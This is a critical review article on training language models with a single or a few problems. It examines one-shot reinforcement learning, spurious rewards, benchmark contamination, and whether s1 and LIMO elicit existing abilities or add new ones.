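Training on the best single problem roughly doubled Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's scores. On MATH500 the model went from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on all 1,209 problems gave 73.6% and 35.9%. The best problem, ranked thirteenth, gives three points on a circle and requires the slope of a line that cuts the circle in a chord of length 4. The base model solved it in 21.9% of attempts. Training on the wind problem alone gave almost the same results, 72.8% and 35.0%. Training on both problems gave 74.8% and 36.6%, but the 1.2-point gain on MATH500 over the best single problem is only six questions.

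Much of the increase came from the model learning to end its answers in the format the grading program expected. In the abstract of the NeurIPS version, Wang and colleagues report a gain beyond this format correction of 8.6 points on MATH500 and 7.0 points on average.

Without any of this training, Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 73.4% on MATH500 and averaged 35.6%. One-problem training therefore brought the base model to about the level that Alibaba had already reached by ordinary post-training. Applying it to the instruction-tuned version added just 1.5 points.

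The table gives average scores over the six tests. The last column shows how much of the improvement from training on 1,209 problems was reached by training on just one. The first row uses the circle problem and the others use the wind problem.

| Starting model | Before | One problem | 1,209 problems | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.7 | 35.9 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.8 | 87% |
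| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 22.0 | 65% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 49.1 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6 | 37.1 | 38.2 | 58% |

Training on one problem came close to matching training on the full set only for the two Qwen mathematics base models. The problems were ranked using the smaller model's training record, so the wind problem may have suited the other models less well. Adding a few more problems closed most of the gap. Training on four problems brought the 7B model to 42.5%, and training on sixteen brought the distilled model to 47.9% and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B to 21.0%.

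The Llama results are hard to interpret. Training on two problems gave 21.0%, better than training on the full set, but all the gains were small and nearly every run began to deteriorate before step 200.

The team saved each model every 20 steps and reported the version with the highest average score on the same tests used for the final results. This somewhat inflates the trained models' scores, although it applies to both the one-problem and full-set runs. The largest model they trained had 7 billion parameters, and they left programming tasks for future work.

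### Which problems worked

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each of 14 problems separately. Twelve of them raised its best MATH500 score to between 64.0% and 74.4%. Of the other two, one had a wrong recorded answer and one was too hard, so the model almost never earned a reward. These two still raised the score by 18 and 9 points, which shows that some of the improvement does not depend on rewarding correct answers.

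The variance ranking was a weak guide. Training on the problem ranked last of the 1,209 gave 72.2%, compared with 70.6% for the problem ranked second. The ranking may help more in selecting a group of problems. On the 7B model, training on the sixteen top-ranked problems gave an average of 42.5%, compared with 40.2% for sixteen random ones.

The subject of the training problem mattered surprisingly little. Training on the circle problem, which is a geometry problem, raised the model's score on MATH500's number theory questions from 24.2% to 83.9%, while training on one of the number theory problems raised it only to 66.1%. Training on the circle problem also improved results on ARC, a set of school science questions. The score on ARC's easier part rose from 48.0% to 55.8%, whereas training on the 1,209 mathematics problems lowered it to 42.2%.

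To test whether the wind problem's value lay only in its difficult last step, Wang and colleagues trained the model on that step alone, asking it to calculate the cube root of 2,048. The model's average score reached 30.0%, compared with 35.0% for the full problem. The researchers suggest that the longer problem gives the model more room to vary its reasoning.

The 7B model achieved much of the improvement without any training. The team put the wind problem and a solution the model had written in the prompt, then asked the test question. This raised its average score from 22.4% to 37.4%, compared with 40.2% after reinforcement learning. The same prompt raised the 1.5B model's score only to 25.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 35.0%.

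The prompting result is fragile, however. According to Wang's slides, using the circle problem as the worked example lowered scores, and the wind problem did not help a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model or Llama-3.2-3B. Still, the 7B result is good evidence that the model could already do much of this mathematics, since one worked example in a prompt can hardly have taught it.

### Improvement after the problem is solved

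In both main runs, the model's accuracy on its training problem approached 100% before step 100, but its test scores kept rising. Wang and colleagues call this post-saturation generalisation. With the wind problem, the average test score rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With the circle problem, it rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

The circle run was partly catching up. Its average was still about 26% at step 500, whereas the wind run had reached nearly 32% by step 100. The model therefore got most of the benefit of the wind problem before fully mastering it.

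Training still changes the model after that point because the model occasionally fails. The entropy term keeps the model's output varied enough to cause these failures. When all eight attempts in a group are right, every advantage is zero, and so is the policy-gradient term. But at 99.5% accuracy, about five of the 1,024 attempts in a step are wrong. A wrong attempt in a group with seven right ones gets an advantage of −2.65, and the right ones get +0.38 each.

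Wang and colleagues suggest that the entropy term pushes the model to try new ways of reasoning, and the policy-gradient term suppresses those that give a wrong answer on the solved problem. They found that the policy-gradient signal stayed above zero after step 100, as this explanation requires. In a run without the entropy term, test scores improved little after step 150. They present the explanation as a hypothesis, and others could fit the same observations.

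During training on the wind problem, the model's solutions to it had become longer and more varied in style by step 1,300. By step 1,860, the correct calculation was mixed with fragments of several languages and computer code. The reward depended only on the final answer, so it did not penalize the nonsense.

The model's answers to test questions stayed readable, and it scored 74% on MATH500 at that point. One test question was to find the roots of (x − 3)³ + (x − 7)³ = (2x − 10)³. Before training, the model copied out the question, repeated a stray word and never gave an answer. At step 1,860, it used a standard theorem to work through the possible whole-number roots. The words "rethink", "recheck" and "recalculate" became more frequent in its test answers late in training, but these counts don't measure how well it checked its work.

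### What each part of the loss contributed

Mastering the training data first and improving on tests later resembles grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly learns to generalise. Grokking depends heavily on methods such as weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's parameters during training. Wang and colleagues tested whether the two are related by training on the wind problem with different parts of the loss removed. The table shows the best score on each test.

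| What the training included | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient only | 71.8 | 15.4 |
| Policy gradient, weight decay | 71.4 | 16.3 |
| Policy gradient, weight decay, KL | 70.8 | 15.0 |
| Policy gradient, weight decay, KL, entropy | 74.8 | 17.5 |
| Policy gradient, entropy | 75.6 | 17.1 |
| Weight decay, KL | 39.0 | 10.0 |
| Entropy only | 63.4 | 8.8 |

The policy-gradient term alone produced nearly all the improvement. Adding weight decay and the KL penalty did not increase the gain, and using them without the policy-gradient term had almost no effect, which counts against grokking as an explanation.

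Without any reward, the entropy term raised the MATH500 score to 63.4%, achieving most of the complete method's gain. Its effect was much weaker on harder tests, and the average over all six tests reached only 25.0%, compared with 35.0% for the complete method. The policy-gradient term's own contribution is therefore clearer on the harder tests than on MATH500.

Small differences in the table mean little. Saving the untrained model at a different numerical precision changed its MATH500 score from 36.0% to 39.6%, which is about as large as the apparent benefit of adding entropy to the other terms. The evidence that the policy gradient matters is therefore much stronger than the evidence that adding entropy helps further.

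### A problem written for the purpose

In later work on one-problem training, some of the LIMR researchers, working with Alibaba, tried to design a better problem. Another group kept a small pool of problems and chose a different one for each update.

In *One Sample to Rule Them All* (January 2026), Li, Huang and colleagues tested whether training on a single problem could improve reasoning across the sciences and humanities. They applied their method, polymath learning, to Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose base model. As in the earlier experiment, they filled each batch with 128 copies of one problem, but they sampled 16 attempts per copy and trained for only 140 steps.

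The researchers had strong models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, write problems that combined physics, chemistry and biology, and recorded the answers on which the models agreed. Another model then listed the mathematical skills each problem required, and the researchers chose the problem that required the widest range of skills.

The winning problem asks for the minimum number of photons of a given wavelength needed to break all 30 hydrogen bonds holding together a DNA fragment of 11 base pairs. The recorded answer is 2, which appears to be wrong. By the problem's own figures, the bonds require 600 kilojoules per mole and two photons supply about 598.5, so the answer should strictly be 3. Training on the problem still worked, as it did with the wind problem, whose recorded answer was also slightly wrong.

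| Training data | Mathematics | Average over all subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4 | 6.4 |
| Full MATH set, about 8,000 problems | 37.2 | 19.5 |
| LIMR's 1,389 problems | 38.0 | 25.0 |
| Best single problem from MATH | 38.0 | 29.2 |
| The DNA problem | 38.3 | 30.8 |

Training on one problem worked as well as training on thousands in mathematics, and better in other subjects. Li, Huang and colleagues attribute the DNA problem's success to the variety of skills it requires. They also found that training on the larger mathematics sets started to harm performance in other subjects, while one-problem training was more stable. Both larger sets contain only mathematics, so the comparison is less favourable to the DNA problem than it looks. A large set of problems from many subjects would be a better test of whether one example can replace thousands.

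The starting scores are also a reason for caution. The untrained model scored between 3% and 5% in physics, chemistry, biology and computer science. Random guessing would score higher on many multiple-choice tests, so the model probably often failed to give an answer that the marking program could read.

The choice of problem also mattered more here than in the earlier study. Training on one geometry problem from MATH lowered the model's mathematics score from 20.4% to 15.5%, although its average over all subjects rose to 23.8%.

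Training on one problem may also work without reinforcement learning. Li, Huang and colleagues cite an earlier project that achieved similar gains by distilling reasoning from strong commercial models. That approach again requires a teacher model, whose solutions can contain much more information than the problem itself.

### A different problem for each update

*Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) changed the training procedure. Its method uses a pool of 16 problems and selects one for each update, which is what "one-shot" refers to.

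At each step, the model makes one attempt at every problem in a batch. The software keeps a running estimate of how much the reward on each problem varies. It then gives each problem a score:

$$S_i = \sigma_i + \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{H_i - \mu_H}{\delta_H}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\log(t+1)}{n_i+1}}$$

The first term, σ_i, is the standard deviation of the problem's rewards. In the second, H_i is the entropy of the model's output on that problem, μ_H and δ_H are the mean and standard deviation of entropy across the batch, t is the step number, and n_i is the number of times the software has picked the problem. A problem scores highly if its rewards vary, if the model is unsure how to answer it, or if the software has rarely picked it.

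The model makits full set of G attempts only at the highest-scoring problem. For a batch of K problems, this takes G + K − 1 attempts, while ordinary GRPO takes G × K. With 16 problems and G = 8, that is 23 attempts instead of 128.

On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the new method averaged 49.6% over six tests, the same as ordinary GRPO trained on all 1,209 problems. Ordinary GRPO with just 16 problems reached 48.4%, so most of the saving in data came from using a smaller pool. With eight problems, the new method fell to 42.9% and ordinary GRPO to 44.0%. Choosing problems carefully mainly made training faster. After 10,000 attempts, the new method had reached 46.1% and ordinary GRPO 35.2%, but the difference disappeared in longer runs.

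Zhang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for small datasets. Under their assumptions, the expected gap between the model and the best achievable performance shrinks by a fixed proportion at each update. The number of updates needed to reduce the gap from ε to ε′ therefore grows only with ln(ε/ε′). This bounds the number of updates but not the number of different problems needed. The proof assumes that each update, on average, moves the model in the right direction for the whole range of problems. A fixed pool of 16 problems does not guarantee that, so the case for using 16 rests on the experiments.

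Their results are less favourable to one-problem training than Wang and colleagues' were. It averaged 43.5%, six points below training on the full set. But they left out the entropy term and stopped after 1,000 steps, half the length of Wang and colleagues' runs. Both choices would tend to limit the late improvement seen in the original runs, so the experiment does not refute the earlier result. It suggests that the success of one-problem training depends on the details of the method, and that training on 16 problems is safer.

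## How much of the reported gain is real

Training on a single problem doubled Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH500, but a score can double without the model reasoning any better. The model may have learned to write its answers in a form that the grading program can read. It may have seen the test problems during pretraining, so that further training mainly helps it recall them. Or its score before training may have been too low because of how the researchers prompted it. The reinforcement learning experiments provide evidence for all three explanations. They are less convincing for s1 and LIMO, which started from a model that already answered questions properly.

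### Learning to finish an answer

The grading program looks for a final answer inside \boxed{}, a typesetting command that draws a box around it. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B used the command in only about 60% of its MATH500 responses. To find out how much of the gain came from boxing answers more often, Wang and colleagues trained the model with a format reward, which gave 1 point for any answer the program could read, right or wrong.

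With the format reward and all 1,209 problems, the model reached 65.0% on MATH500 and 28.7% on average over the six tests. With the ordinary reward and the best single problem, it reached 73.6% and 35.7%. The differences match the 8.6 and 7.0 points reported in the final abstract as gains not due to format. By this measure, format accounts for 77% of the gain on MATH500 and 61% of the average gain. Training on the wind problem with each reward gives slightly smaller differences of 7.4 and 5.8 points.

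The same correction applies to training on the full set. Training on one problem still worked as well as training on all 1,209, but in both cases the model mostly learned how to present an answer.

"Format" here includes finishing the response as well as boxing the answer. Wang and colleagues had another model, QwQ-32B, look for the correct answer anywhere in the untrained model's responses. It passed 35.8% of them, almost the same as the program's 36.0%, so the untrained model was rarely solving problems and only leaving out the box. But it often failed to finish. As many as 40% of its MATH500 responses ended in repetition, compared with about 2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Learning to stop rambling is a real improvement, but ordinary instruction tuning provides it too.

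Some of the gain came after the model had fixed its format. Between steps 60 and 1,860 of the wind-problem run, the share of MATH500 responses with a boxed answer fell from 97.4% to 94.2%, but accuracy rose from 69.8% to 74.0%. Format also explains much less of the gain on harder problems. On AIME 2024, training on the wind problem raised accuracy from 6.7% to 8.8% with the format reward and to 15.4% with the ordinary reward.

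### Wrong answers as training signals

Wang and colleagues also replaced the wind problem's recorded answer of 12.8 with wrong ones. With the original answer, the model reached 74.8% on MATH500. It still reached 57.0% with 4 as the answer and 64.4% with 929725.

The absurd answer did less harm than the plausible one because the model never wrote 929725. No attempt earned a reward, so the policy-gradient term had no effect. That left the entropy term, which had given 63.4% by itself. But the model did sometimes write 4, so training could push it towards that wrong answer and the faulty working behind it. Compared with earning no reward at all, rewarding the wrong answer lowered the score by about 7 points, and rewarding the original one raised it by about 10. The reward therefore matters, although the first 27 points or so of the gain required no information about mathematics.

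The entropy result came from 20 training steps. With more steps, the output became random and the score fell to zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early gain again came from format correction, which is plausible because a little randomness can break a model out of a repetitive loop.

Wrong answers also reduced scores surprisingly little when the model was trained on the full set. With 60% of the 1,209 answers wrong, the average score was 34.6%, 1.3 points lower than with the original answers. It fell to 31.2% with 90% wrong, below the 35.0% from training on the wind problem alone.

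Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested uninformative rewards more systematically. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps on DeepScaleR problems, changing only the rule for assigning rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH500 before training. The table includes their result for training on one problem.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
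| The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| The correct answer to a single problem | 26.0 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers at random produced almost three-quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct ones. Random rewards also produced a larger gain than the format reward, so learning to box an answer cannot fully explain this model's improvement.

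Shao and colleagues got very different results when they used the same rewards to train models outside the Qwen family, namely Meta's Llama 3 models and OLMo2, from the Allen Institute for AI. The uninformative rewards mostly left scores flat or lowered them, and the OLMo models improved substantially only with rewards based on correct answers. One-problem training also worked well on Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math but, with few exceptions, did little for the other models.

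### How a coin flip can raise a score

Shao and colleagues' explanation starts with a behavior they call code reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often answers a mathematics question by writing a short Python program and predicting its output, although it cannot run the program. Before training, it did this in 65% of its MATH500 responses, and it was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training with any of the uninformative rewards raised the share of responses using code to about 90% or more. On average across the rewards, questions on which the model switched from words to code accounted for 58.3% of the total gain.

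The researchers then changed the habit directly. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4%, but the same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. In another experiment, they withheld the reward from any response that contained code. The format reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but rewarding correct answers still helped, which is evidence that accurate rewards do more than strengthen this one habit. Rewarding wrong answers also kept its full effect on MATH500, so writing code cannot be the only habit involved, and less repetition may be another.

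By contrast, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B used code in 92.2% of responses but did better without it. Almost all its gain came from questions on which it switched from code to words.

Random rewards can push a model in a consistent direction, even though they are unrelated to the quality of its attempts and their upward and downward pushes should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues trace the imbalance to the clip in GRPO's loss. With the limit at 20%, a common setting, the clip blocks further upward pushes once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, and further downward pushes once it has fallen by that much. A token with a probability of 0.01 can reach either limit, but one at 0.9 can reach only the lower limit, because a 20% rise would take it above 1. Past the lower limit, only upward pushes still take effect. Over many updates, this makes the model more likely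 to write what it was already likely to write.

When the team turned the clip off, random rewards did not reproduce the rise in code use and accuracy within 650 steps. That supports the explanation, although these runs varied a lot and some improved by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly describes clipped training on random rewards as mainly changing how varied the model's output is. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains on Qwen models can appear without any improvement in capability.

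### Memorised test problems

A simpler reason Qwen models respond to almost any reward may be that the test questions were in their training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models the first part of a test problem and asking them to continue. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the MATH500 question word for word, including the number 2²⁴, and then solved it. Llama3.1-8B made up a different question.

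The table shows how often each model reproduced the last 40% of a problem exactly. Minerva Math is a set of university science problems, and LiveMathBench is a test whose May 2025 version came out after the Qwen2.5 models.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC 2023 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
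| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of MATH500 problems correctly when it saw only the first 60% of each problem's text, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench. That contrast is very hard to explain unless many of the older MATH500 problems, probably with solutions, were in the pretraining data.

Contamination alone does not explain why a score rises during training, since the model had already memorized the same material before training began. Wu and colleagues argue that uninformative rewards help the model retrieve that material. To test this, they built RandomCalculation, which generates long arithmetic expressions from random numbers, so no model can have seen them. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these expressions, correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards made training unstable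 with no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model.

This is good evidence that correct rewards can teach something real, but it is weaker evidence for retrieval. Arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems in more than novelty. The model may have no better habit to switch to when solving them, in which case random rewards would fail even if memory had nothing to do with the gains on MATH500. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answered familiar problems correctly after they changed the numbers, which it could not have done by recalling a stored answer. Yet it stopped using code when they put the problems in a different setting. It seems to have memorised types of problem and ways of solving them, as well as some particular answers.

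*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the layers in Qwen2.5 that retrieve memorised answers after training on spurious rewards. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A question the model had learned to solve would also meet this definition, so the method assumes part of what it is meant to show.

The two AIME exams offer a cleaner comparison because they have the same format and only the 2024 exam shows signs of leakage. On AIME 2024, correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.3 points, and random rewards and rewards for wrong answers each raised it by 10.2. On AIME 2025, correct rewards were clearly better, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Most of the benefit of uninformative rewards disappeared on problems the model could not have seen. *Exploration vs Exploitation* describes its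 training data as uncontaminated, but that does not help if the test problems have leaked.

### Low starting scores

A reported gain also depends on the baseline score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse when given questions in the official chat template, the standard text that marks who is speaking. Alibaba had not trained the base models on that template. Without it, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about as high on MATH500 before reinforcement learning as after it. Much of the apparent gain therefore only made up for a poor prompt. The model is so sensitive to its prompt that Shao and colleagues could sometimes raise its score substantially by adding meaningless placeholder text.

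Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised the same complaint against a series of reinforcement learning papers, beginning with *Spurious Rewards*. They compared each paper's starting scores with those published by the model developers or with standardised evaluations from the Sober Reasoning project. They argued that a method meant to improve reasoning should at least raise scores more than adding a few worked examples to the prompt, which requires no training.

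One-problem training passes that test, though only narrowly on the 7B model, which gained almost as much from having the wind problem and a solution in its prompt. But the wind problem was an unusually good prompt. The model scored 75.4% on MATH500 with it, and only 59.2% with four examples that Qwen's developers supply for this purpose.

The dispute over s1 and LIMO concerns the AIME 2024 score of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct before fine-tuning, which s1 reports as 26.7% and LIMO as 16.5%. The first figure is 8 of 30 problems. The second is not a whole number of problems, so it must be an average over repeated attempts. Differences in prompts, length limits or sampling could easily account for the gap of about three problems. With the higher starting score, LIMO's gain would shrink from 46.8 points to 36.6, which is still very large.

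### Which gains are larger than the noise

If a model's true accuracy is p, its score on n problems has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 30 problems and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 9.1 percentage points, or almost three problems. The difference between two scores includes the uncertainty of both. The table applies this to the main results. For one-problem training, it compares the ordinary reward with the format reward on the wind problem to isolate the gain beyond format.

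| Experiment | Test | Scores compared | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1, without "Wait" | AIME 2024 | 26.7 and 50.0 | 23.3 | 12.2 |
| s1, without "Wait" | MATH500 | 84.0 and 92.6 | 8.6 | 2.0 |
| s1, without "Wait" | GPQA Diamond | 49.0 and 56.6 | 7.6 | 5.0 |
| LIMO | AIME 2024 | 16.5 and 63.3 | 46.8 | 11.1 |
| LIMO | MATH500 | 79.4 and 95.6 | 16.2 | 2.0 |
| LIMO | GPQA Diamond | 48.0 and 70.7 | 22.7 | 4.8 |
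| One problem, beyond format | MATH500 | 65.4 and 72.8 | 7.4 | 2.9 |
| One problem, beyond format | Minerva Math | 22.1 and 29.8 | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| One problem, beyond format | AIME 2025 | 3.8 and 7.1 | 3.3 | 5.8 |

As a rough guide, a difference of less than two standard errors could be due to chance. These standard errors are somewhat too large, because the models in each row answered the same questions and because averaging repeated attempts reduces the noise. But they don't account for other problems, such as choosing the saved version of a model that scored best on the test.

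Most of the reported gain from SFT is real. Better formatting can explain little of it, since the starting model already scored around 80% on MATH500. All three of LIMO's gains are larger than four standard errors. The evidence for s1 is weaker, and only its MATH500 result is clearly beyond chance when taken alone.

Contamination remains a concern for both, because the training data for Qwen2.5 models included many MATH500 and some AIME 2024 problems. The best evidence that contamination doesn't explain all of the gains is the rise from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME 2025 when DeepSeek-R1's traces replaced Gemini's in the s1 training set. The training questions, DeepSeek-R1 and the starting model all predate that exam, so memorised answers cannot explain the difference. However, the difference is seven problems out of 30, about 1.9 standard errors, so it should be checked on a larger test. LIMO's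 22.7-point gain on GPQA, a science test far from its training data, is further evidence that the gains are not only due to contamination.

Much less of the reported gain holds up for reinforcement learning on one problem. Improved formatting explains all but about 7 to 9 of the 37 points gained on MATH500, and the model had partly memorised that test. The 7.7-point gain on Minerva Math is better evidence because that test shows almost no sign of leakage, but the gain is only about two standard errors. On AIME 2025 the difference is a single problem. The method also did little for most models outside the Qwen family, or for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

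Training on one problem therefore probably improves the reasoning of Qwen's mathematics models a little, as well as teaching them to finish their answers. It could match training on 1,209 problems largely because the larger set taught those models little more.

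## Bringing out an ability and adding one

The s1 and LIMO teams attribute their gains to elicitation, which means making a model reliably use an ability it already has in some form. In acquisition, by contrast, training gives the model an ability or knowledge it did not have. The difference matters for limits on compute because, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes, people with few resources may be able to elicit a latent ability with very little data and compute. Both elicitation and acquisition raise test scores, so a higher score is not enough to tell which has occurred.

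A language model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible string of tokens, so in principle it can write anything. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) therefore count a behaviour as accessible only if the model can produce it in practice, with limited attempts, search and training. Elicitation makes accessible behaviour more reliable, while acquisition, which they call "capability creation", makes previously inaccessible behaviour accessible.

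These definitions apply to any training method. Fine-tuning on solutions that the model could have written itself is elicitation, while fine-tuning on a stronger teacher's solutions may be acquisition. Reinforcement learning that only makes the model's better attempts more common is also elicitation. But the distinction depends on the budget, which Li and Liu do not fix. A model that fails to show an ability in ten attempts may show it in a thousand.

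### From LIMA to LIMO

The idea that post-training mostly brings out abilities a model already has goes back to *LIMA* (2023), which named it the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment (the training that turns a base model into an assistant) teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment. *LIMA* collected 1,000 prompts and responses, mainly from question-and-answer forums and from people who wrote them for the purpose. The prompts covered many subjects, but the responses shared one style.

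A small dataset's success is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because a thousand examples might also teach the model something new. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) similarly objects that studies of this kind show that lightweight methods can align a model to some degree, but do not measure how much of what alignment adds is superficial.

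LIMO extended the idea from style to reasoning. This is a much bolder claim, because a model can pick up a tone of voice from examples but cannot solve a new competition problem by copying the layout of old ones. Ye and colleagues' first premise is that the model's parameters already contain the knowledge that the task requires. They support this by pointing to the growth of mathematics in pretraining. By their figures, Llama 2 used 1.8 trillion tokens of all kinds, and Llama 3 used 3.7 trillion for mathematical reasoning alone. Their second premise is that the example traces break hard problems into explicit steps and so serve as templates for using that knowledge. The model also needs room to write at length.

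They conclude from this that the number of examples needed depends on how complete the model's knowledge is and how good the examples are, not on how hard the task is. They suggest that the same could hold for any reasoning ability, however complex.

The evidence for the second premise is fairly good. In the February version of LIMO's experiment on trace quality, models trained on the best traces scored about 15 points higher on AIME 2024 and 12 points higher on MATH500 than models trained on the worst traces for the same questions. The first premise is harder to test because there is no separate measure of how complete a model's knowledge is. If a thousand examples fail to produce an ability, a defender of the hypothesis can always say that the knowledge was incomplete.

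Ye and colleagues tried to test whether the gains depend on pretraining by fine-tuning Qwen1.5-32B-Chat and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the same 817 examples. The two models have the same architecture and size, but Alibaba pretrained the later one on better data, particularly in mathematics and code. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 scored 57.1% on AIME 2024 and 94.8% on MATH500, while Qwen1.5 scored 10.0% and 60.4%.

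This shows that the examples alone do not produce the ability, and that model size alone does not explain why they work on Qwen2.5. It does not show that mathematical knowledge from pretraining makes the difference. Qwen2.5 scored 16.5% on AIME 2024 before any fine-tuning, which is more than Qwen1.5 scored after it. The paper gives no score for Qwen1.5 before fine-tuning, so that model's gain can't be calculated from it. Alibaba's post-training also changed between the two generations, and Qwen2.5 had seen many of the test problems. The examples may also have suited Qwen2.5 better, since Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct generated some of the candidate solutions.

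### Counting successes over many attempts

A more direct way to find out what a model could do before training is to let it try each problem many times. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem per attempt will usually fail on a single try. Over 64 attempts, its chance of at least one right answer is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%.

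Researchers average pass@k over all the problems in a test, and models with the same pass@1 can have very different scores at larger k. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With ten attempts per problem, the first model reaches 99.9% and the second stays at 50%.

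Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to compare models before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B, and versions of these models that other researchers had trained with GRPO. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva Math, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

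Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already find, but narrows the range of problems it can solve at all. On AIME 2024, the base model also solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved.

Given enough attempts, a model may also hit the right number by luck. To check, the researchers read the base model's working on problems it rarely solved. It had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and to five of six from AIME 2024. Programming tests, which are much harder to pass by guessing, showed the same pattern, although the starting models in that comparison had already been post-trained. Memorised test problems could also inflate the Qwen base models' results, since one attempt in a hundred might recall a stored answer. Memorisation is a less likely explanation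 for Llama, which showed the same crossover.

There is less support for the further claim that the base model could already have written all of the trained model's solutions. That claim rests partly on the probabilities the base model assigned to those solutions, which were calculated for only two AIME problems.

Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on R1's traces, scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues infer that a teacher can pass on ways of reasoning that the student did not have. This complicates the usual explanation of s1 and LIMO, because both also trained on stronger models' traces and may have gained new abilities as well as bringing out existing ones. But DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples. Comparing s1 and LIMO with their starting model over many attempts per problem would show whether about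 a thousand examples can also add abilities.

### Narrowing first and widening later

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, argue that reinforcement learning can both narrow and widen what a model solves, at different stages of training. They analyse a single choice among possible next tokens. The model gives each token v a score z_v and converts the scores into probabilities π(v). On average, one update changes a token's score by

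$$\mathbb{E}(\Delta z_v) = \eta\,\pi(v)\Big[(1-\pi(v))\,\hat A(v) - \sum_{u \neq v}\pi(u)\,\hat A(u)\Big]$$

Here η is the learning rate and Â(v) is the token's advantage. The bracket is that advantage minus the probability-weighted average advantage of all tokens. Because π(v) multiplies the expression, the update is small for a token the model rarely picks, even if it is the best one.

Suppose a model is choosing among three tokens. A mediocre token has a probability of 0.50 and leads to a right answer half the time. A bad one has a probability of 0.49 and never leads to a right answer. The best one has a probability of 0.01 and always does. The average success rate is 0.26, so training raises the mediocre token's score in proportion to 0.50 × (0.50 − 0.26) = 0.12, and the best token's in proportion to 0.01 × (1 − 0.26) ≈ 0.007. In this narrowing stage, training therefore favours the mediocre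 token, and the best one can become even rarer as the mediocre one takes over.

Once the mediocre token has reached a probability of 0.98 and the other two have 0.01 each, the average success rate is 0.50, the same as the mediocre token's own, so its score stops rising. The best token's score still rises, in proportion to 0.01 × 0.50, and training slowly begins to shift probability towards it. On this account, Yue and colleagues' trained models had stopped in the narrowing stage.

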